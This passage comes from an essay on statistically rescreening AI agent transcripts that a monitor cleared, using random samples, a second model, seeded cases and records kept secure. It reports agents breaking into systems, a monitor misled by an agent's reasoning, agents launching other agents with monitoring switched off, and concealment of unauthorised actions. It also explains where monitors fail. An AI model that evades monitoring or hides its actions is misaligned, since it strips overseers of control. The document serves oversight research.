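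Weighting each bad transcript found by the inverse of its sampling probability gives the right total on average, but the estimate for a single month is hardly usable. A bad transcript counts as 10 if it comes from the high-scoring group and as 990 if it comes from the low-scoring group. In 99 months out of 100, staff find nothing in the low-scoring group, and the estimate is usually between 0 and 30. In the month when they do find one, the estimate jumps to about 1,000.

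The company should keep the random half even though it almost never finds anything, because only those readings can reveal misbehaviour that gets very low scores.

### Adding a second model

A second AI model can read many more transcripts than people can. Suppose it reads a random 200,000 of the cleared transcripts, which contain four bad ones on average. If it flags 75% of bad transcripts and 0.5% of harmless ones, it sends staff an average of three bad transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones. Staff read all of these and use their other 1,000 readings for a random sample of the roughly 199,000 transcripts that both models cleared.

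Staff now find three bad transcripts a month on average and have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the company knows that the second model detects 75% of the monitor's misses, it can also estimate the total number of bad transcripts. Finding three gives an estimate of 3 ÷ (0.20 × 0.75) = 20, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 58. The miss rate is then between about 5% and 42%, which is still a wide range but much narrower than 0% to 95%.

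The 1,000 random readings would turn up a bad transcript only about once in 200 months. They are still the only direct check on what both models miss, and if they turn up none, the upper limit on such cases is about 3,000 in the million. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) similarly concludes that when an imperfect AI judge is used to rank language models, reliable inference requires people to keep sampling.

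The second model finds more bad transcripts if its sample also takes account of the monitor's scores. If it reads all 10,000 high-scoring transcripts and a random 190,000 of the others, its sample contains about 12 bad transcripts, and it flags about nine of them. In the estimate, each bad transcript it finds in the high-scoring group counts as one, and each one it finds among the others counts as about five.

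These gains depend on a low rate of false alarms. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had two AI models look for faults in tests of AI agents, such as answers left where the agent could find them. The models wrongly flagged between 3% and 16% of sound transcripts, depending on the model and the type of fault. Even a 3% rate would produce 6,000 false alarms in 200,000 transcripts. Staff could read only about a sixth of the flags and would find an average of half a bad transcript a month, fewer than with the even split and no second model. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, so a low rate is achievable, though a stricter threshold probably misses more bad transcripts.

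The amount of text is less of an obstacle. If transcripts average 50,000 tokens, the second model has to read ten billion tokens a month. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR's investigators, working on the Hugging Face incident, had OpenAI raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher rate, ten billion tokens take 25 minutes.

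### When both models miss the same cases

The estimate of 20 is wrong if the two models share blind spots. Suppose the second model recognises 75% of bad transcripts in general but only 15% of those that the monitor missed:

| How the company uses its 2,000 readings | Bad transcripts found if the second model catches 75% of the monitor's misses | If it catches 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample, no second model | 0.04 | 0.04 |
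| Even split by score, no second model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second model reads a random 200,000 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Second model reads the 10,000 high-scoring and 190,000 others | 8.9 | 1.8 |

If the second model shares the first model's blind spots, it finds fewer bad transcripts by reading a random sample than people do using the scores alone. It also gives false reassurance, because a company that still assumed the 75% detection rate would estimate four bad transcripts on average instead of 20. In more than half of months, the company would find none in the random 200,000 and conclude that there were fewer than about 20, when the evidence showed only that there were fewer than about 100.

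The results from Mohl and colleagues suggest that this is a realistic worry. They had people grade a random selection of both flagged and unflagged transcripts and weighted the results by sampling probability. The last column here is calculated from their figures:

| Type of fault | Recognised by GPT-5.4 | Recognised by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Recognised by at least one | Share of GPT-5.4's misses that Sonnet caught |
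|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within the agent's reach | 70% | 42% | 75% | 17% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 48% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% | 0% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |

For answers within reach, Sonnet recognised 42% of all faults but only 17% of those that GPT-5.4 had missed. For unclear formats, it did about as well on GPT-5.4's misses as on faults in general. The company therefore can't apply one correction to every kind of misbehaviour. The percentages are rough, since people confirmed few faults of each type. The graders could also see the models' verdicts, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

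Choosing a model from another developer helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer, but also if they are individually more accurate, so the best available models may be poor checks on each other. Adding many models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that comparing models' answers won't reveal the cases they all get wrong, because the models agree on those cases.

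A better approach is to give the second model different information. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the break-ins by its own models, they missed the one by Claude Mythos 5. The agent's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm. But other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the results of single actions, without the earlier context, were much more likely to identify evidence of a real system. A second model that reads only actions and results could not be misled by the agent's reasoning. It would also miss the clues that reasoning often contains, so it should supplement a monitor that reads the reasoning.

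The company can also measure the overlap directly. For example, it could run 1,000 synthetic attacks past the monitor and give the 200 that the monitor clears to the second model. If the second model flags 30 of those 200, the correction should use 15%, even if the second model flags a larger share of the full 1,000. This method covers only the kinds of attack that somebody has thought of.

### Statistical methods for rare failures

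A standard way to correct an AI model's labels is to have people label a random sample and subtract the model's average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula

estimated bad share = share the model flags − average of (model's label − person's label)

where a label is 1 for a bad transcript and 0 for a harmless one. The estimate is right on average, but it is a poor choice when bad cases are very rare. In the illustration, the second model would raise about 5,000 false alarms per million transcripts, and 2,000 human labels can't measure that number precisely. The paper's variance formula implies a typical error of about 1,600 bad transcripts. If the company ignored the second model and scaled up a uniform sample of people's readings, the typical error would be about 100. Having people read every flag removes this problem, because no false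 alarm then enters the estimate.

The second model's sensitivity probably also varies with the score, because obvious cases tend to score higher. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) deals with this by grouping cases by the judge's confidence and estimating its error rates separately in each group. The paper uses groups of equal size, which would work badly here because, with ten groups, the 10,000 high-scoring transcripts would share a group with 90,000 others.

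Checking the figures repeatedly makes it more likely that at least one limit will be wrong. If a company calculates a 95% upper limit every month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one wrong limit in a year is up to 46%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a limit that remains valid however often developers check it and whenever they decide to stop testing. It limits the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Companies often want to know this chance most, since they can train their monitors on the kinds of failure they have already found. The paper also shows how labels from a cheap AI labeller can replace some of the reliable labels without making the limit invalid.

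Developers can also deliberately make failures more common when testing a model before release. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails more often, then reduces each output's weight according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on inputs that tend to cause failures, but mixes in ordinary ones so that no single failure gets an enormous weight. The random half of the readings in this design also prevents enormous weights. Both methods estimate how often a model fails, not how often a monitor misses the failure, but a company could run the failures they produce past its monitor. These might be more realistic than attacks that people write.

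### Actions, sessions and linked groups

The company has to decide what counts as one case. A single action is quick to judge, but harmful actions often look ordinary out of context. A session, which is everything one agent did on a task, provides the context but can be very long. Some attacks are visible only across a group of linked sessions, such as those of an agent and its subagents.

The choice affects the count as well. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins across six runs, four of which attacked the same target and were part of one break-in. The number of runs measures how much harmful activity the monitoring missed, while the number of break-ins is a better guide to how many separate things went wrong.

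In this design, the company draws sessions at random, and the reader opens the rest of a session's linked group if anything looks suspicious or the agent exchanged messages with others. Suppose the million sessions form 200,000 groups of five, and the 20 bad sessions make up four whole groups. A random sample of 2,000 sessions has a 4% chance of including at least one bad session. If staff instead read 400 complete groups, also 2,000 sessions, the chance is only 0.8%, because four of every five readings are from groups already sampled.

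A sample of sessions is more likely to include sessions from large groups. With 2,000 readings, a group of five has a 1% chance of being sampled and a group of 700 has a 75% chance. To estimate the number of incidents, the company should weight each one according to its group's chance of being sampled. It should also count incidents rather than sessions when deciding whether a rise warrants an investigation, because otherwise one large incident will look like hundreds of independent misses.

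### Reading more where the possible harm is greater

An agent that can delete a production database deserves more attention than one that can only edit a draft, but companies don't always monitor in proportion to the possible harm. According to rud.is, Anthropic's broader monitor read only 0.2% of the traffic that contained all the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment risk rating.

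Suppose 50,000 of the 990,000 low-scoring transcripts come from agents with access to sensitive systems. If staff read 1,000 transcripts at random, each equally likely to be chosen, about 50 will be sensitive. If none of those 50 is bad, up to 2,970 of the sensitive transcripts could still be bad. If each sensitive transcript is instead ten times as likely to be chosen as an ordinary one, staff read about 350 of them and that limit falls to about 430. The limit for the other 940,000 rises from about 2,970 to 4,300. This trade-off is worthwhile if a miss in the sensitive group could do much more damage.

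The company should define the sensitive group by what the agent could do, such as use passwords, reach the internet or change the monitoring code. It can determine this from its permission records without relying on the agent's account of the task.

### Reading before or after an action takes effect

Unlike a US laboratory handling Pap results, an operator of AI agents can't hold back most work until someone has reread it, but it can do so for a few actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic similarly kept some high-risk training environments paused until people could review them.

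Suppose a company's agents take 5,000 actions a month like publishing software or deleting stored data. The company could hold a random 2% of them until someone had read the transcript, which would mean reading 100 transcripts a month. This would prevent only about 2% of the harm from actions that the automatic checks let through, so the main benefit is measuring how much harm those checks miss.

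Reviewers have to read everything else afterwards, but reading it promptly can still limit the damage. The agents in Anthropic's four incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, so somebody who read a transcript within a few hours could have stopped the attack partway through. Staff also have to act on what they read. In an OpenAI incident described by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

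A sudden surge in flags can also use up the readers' time. If an incident produces 5,000 flags and staff read 50 a week, reading them all will take almost two years. The company should therefore reserve a fixed number of readings for the random sample. Otherwise, staff will drop the sample during an incident, when the monitor is most likely to be failing.

### Keeping the selection and the records out of agents' reach

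The company can publish its sampling rates but must keep the individual draws secret. It should choose sessions after they end, with random numbers that no agent can read or change. If agents write the company's software, people need to review any change to the sampling program themselves. Pistillo and colleagues report, for example, that Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

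The list of sessions also has to be complete. Agents at OpenAI have started other agents with monitoring switched off, and such sessions would never appear on a list the monitor produced. The company can compare the list with its records of computing use, which should account for every session, and investigate any gap.

*AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can take an unauthorised action and try to hide it. In the model, more frequent random audits deter some violations but lead the agent to conceal the rest more thoroughly. The result is theoretical and assumes that the agent weighs its chances of being caught, which current agents may not do. It is still a good reason to secure transcripts against editing by agents before rescreening more of them.

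A company also has to keep its records long enough to search them when an incident is discovered late. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August 2026, about seven months after it happened. Under a 30-day retention limit, it would have had nothing left to search. The Next Web reports that raw transcripts were also the only record Anthropic could search for misuse by its contractors after the lapse in its biological weapons filters. A year is a reasonable minimum for a company's own agents, with longer storage for the sampled sessions and any linked to an incident.

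Customers' transcripts are harder to rescreen because they can contain private or confidential information. Some customers have contracts under which the AI company keeps none of their data, and according to rud.is, even Anthropic's plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days conflicts with what those customers want. A company could start by rescreening only its own agents' work. If it later includes customers' transcripts, it can remove names and passwords before anyone reads them and allow access only on a secure system. The estimates don't apply to customers who refuse, because their transcripts can't be selected, so the company should report their share of its traffic.

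### How long to spend on each transcript

At 15 minutes each, 2,000 readings take 500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for three people. Long transcripts need far more than 15 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents generated while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. This implies a reading speed of about 16,000 tokens an hour. At that speed, a reader covers about 4,000 tokens in 15 minutes and needs about 60 hours to read a million-token transcript.

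Readers have to skip parts of long transcripts, and which parts they skip affects what they find. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests examining only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them. This is useful for learning how agents usually work, but it would miss a harmful action in the middle. The guide also suggests reading a few steps before and after a point of interest, which suits rescreening better. A simple program could list every action that deleted something, used a password, changed a permission or contacted an outside system. The reader would check the whole list and open the surrounding steps wherever an action's purpose was unclear.

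AI-written summaries are quicker to read, but they may leave out the evidence, and readers may defer to them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. Readers should reach their own verdict before seeing any summary or score. The company should also mix the 1,000 flagged transcripts with the 1,000 random ones and not tell readers which are which.

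Readers also need a common scale. Mohl and colleagues used four grades: no evidence of a problem, a possible problem, a clear problem, and a clear problem that affected the result. Graders discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. A company could use a similar scale and count only the top two grades as missed cases, so that a change in how readers grade doubtful cases isn't mistaken for a change in the monitor.

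### Testing the readers with seeded cases

So far the illustration has assumed that readers make no mistakes. Mohl and colleagues calculate that measuring sensitivity to within about eight percentage points takes around 100 confirmed bad cases. If 20 transcripts in a million are bad, people would have to read five million to find that many, so the company has to plant known bad transcripts among the ones they read.

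Other fields routinely test their reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results they don't know in advance. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review flagged transcripts at AI companies.

The company could add ten seeded transcripts a month to the 2,000, which keeps bad cases rare enough for the test to resemble normal work. If readers recognise 40 of the 50 seeded over five months, their sensitivity is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. The earlier estimate of 20 bad transcripts then becomes 20 ÷ 0.80, or 25. Having several people read each transcript may not remove the need for this correction, because rarity tends to distort everyone's judgement in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive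 Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns against assuming that more labels will reliably improve the data.

Some seeded cases should enter before the monitor reads them, to measure how many get past the monitor, the second model and the readers together. Others should be transcripts that the monitor has already cleared, because these are harder to catch and more like the cases that readers need to find. A small group should keep the list of seeded cases so that nobody shuts down a system because of a staged attack or counts one as a real miss.

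### Who should employ the readers

Like a Pap laboratory, the company looks worse with every miss its readers find. So at a minimum, readers should not report to the team that builds the agents or the monitor, and the company shouldn't judge them by how few misses they find.

Outside readers have less reason to overlook misses, but they know less about the company's systems and may not get full access. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its claims about what its monitors cover and detect. They work at Apollo Research, which has an interest in the idea because it has begun a pilot of this kind with OpenAI. One example of outside access is METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, which covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees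 share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. But Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in METR's separate assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

It is probably best to split the work between the company's staff and an outside evaluator. The staff read most of the transcripts, because they can tell an unusual task from a suspicious one. The evaluator draws the sample, holds the list of seeded cases and rereads a random tenth of the transcripts the staff have read, including those in which they found nothing. In the illustration, that is 200 transcripts a month.

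### What the company should publish

The figures that GovAI recommends mostly concern how much work the monitors cover and what happens to synthetic attacks. Rescreening lets a company report on real transcripts that its monitor cleared. It can give details that would help agents evade the monitor to regulators in confidence, and publish the following for each period:

- the number of transcripts that the monitor flagged and cleared, and the share of agents' work that it never read
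- the size of each group of cleared transcripts, and how many of them the second model and people read
- the number of bad transcripts and separate incidents found, by severity
- the estimated number of missed cases and the miss rate, with 95% intervals, or the upper limit if readers found none
- the share of seeded cases that the monitor, the second model and the readers each recognised, and the share that got past all three
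- the usual time from an action to its reading, and from the reading to a remedy
- the share of readings done by people whom the company does not employ
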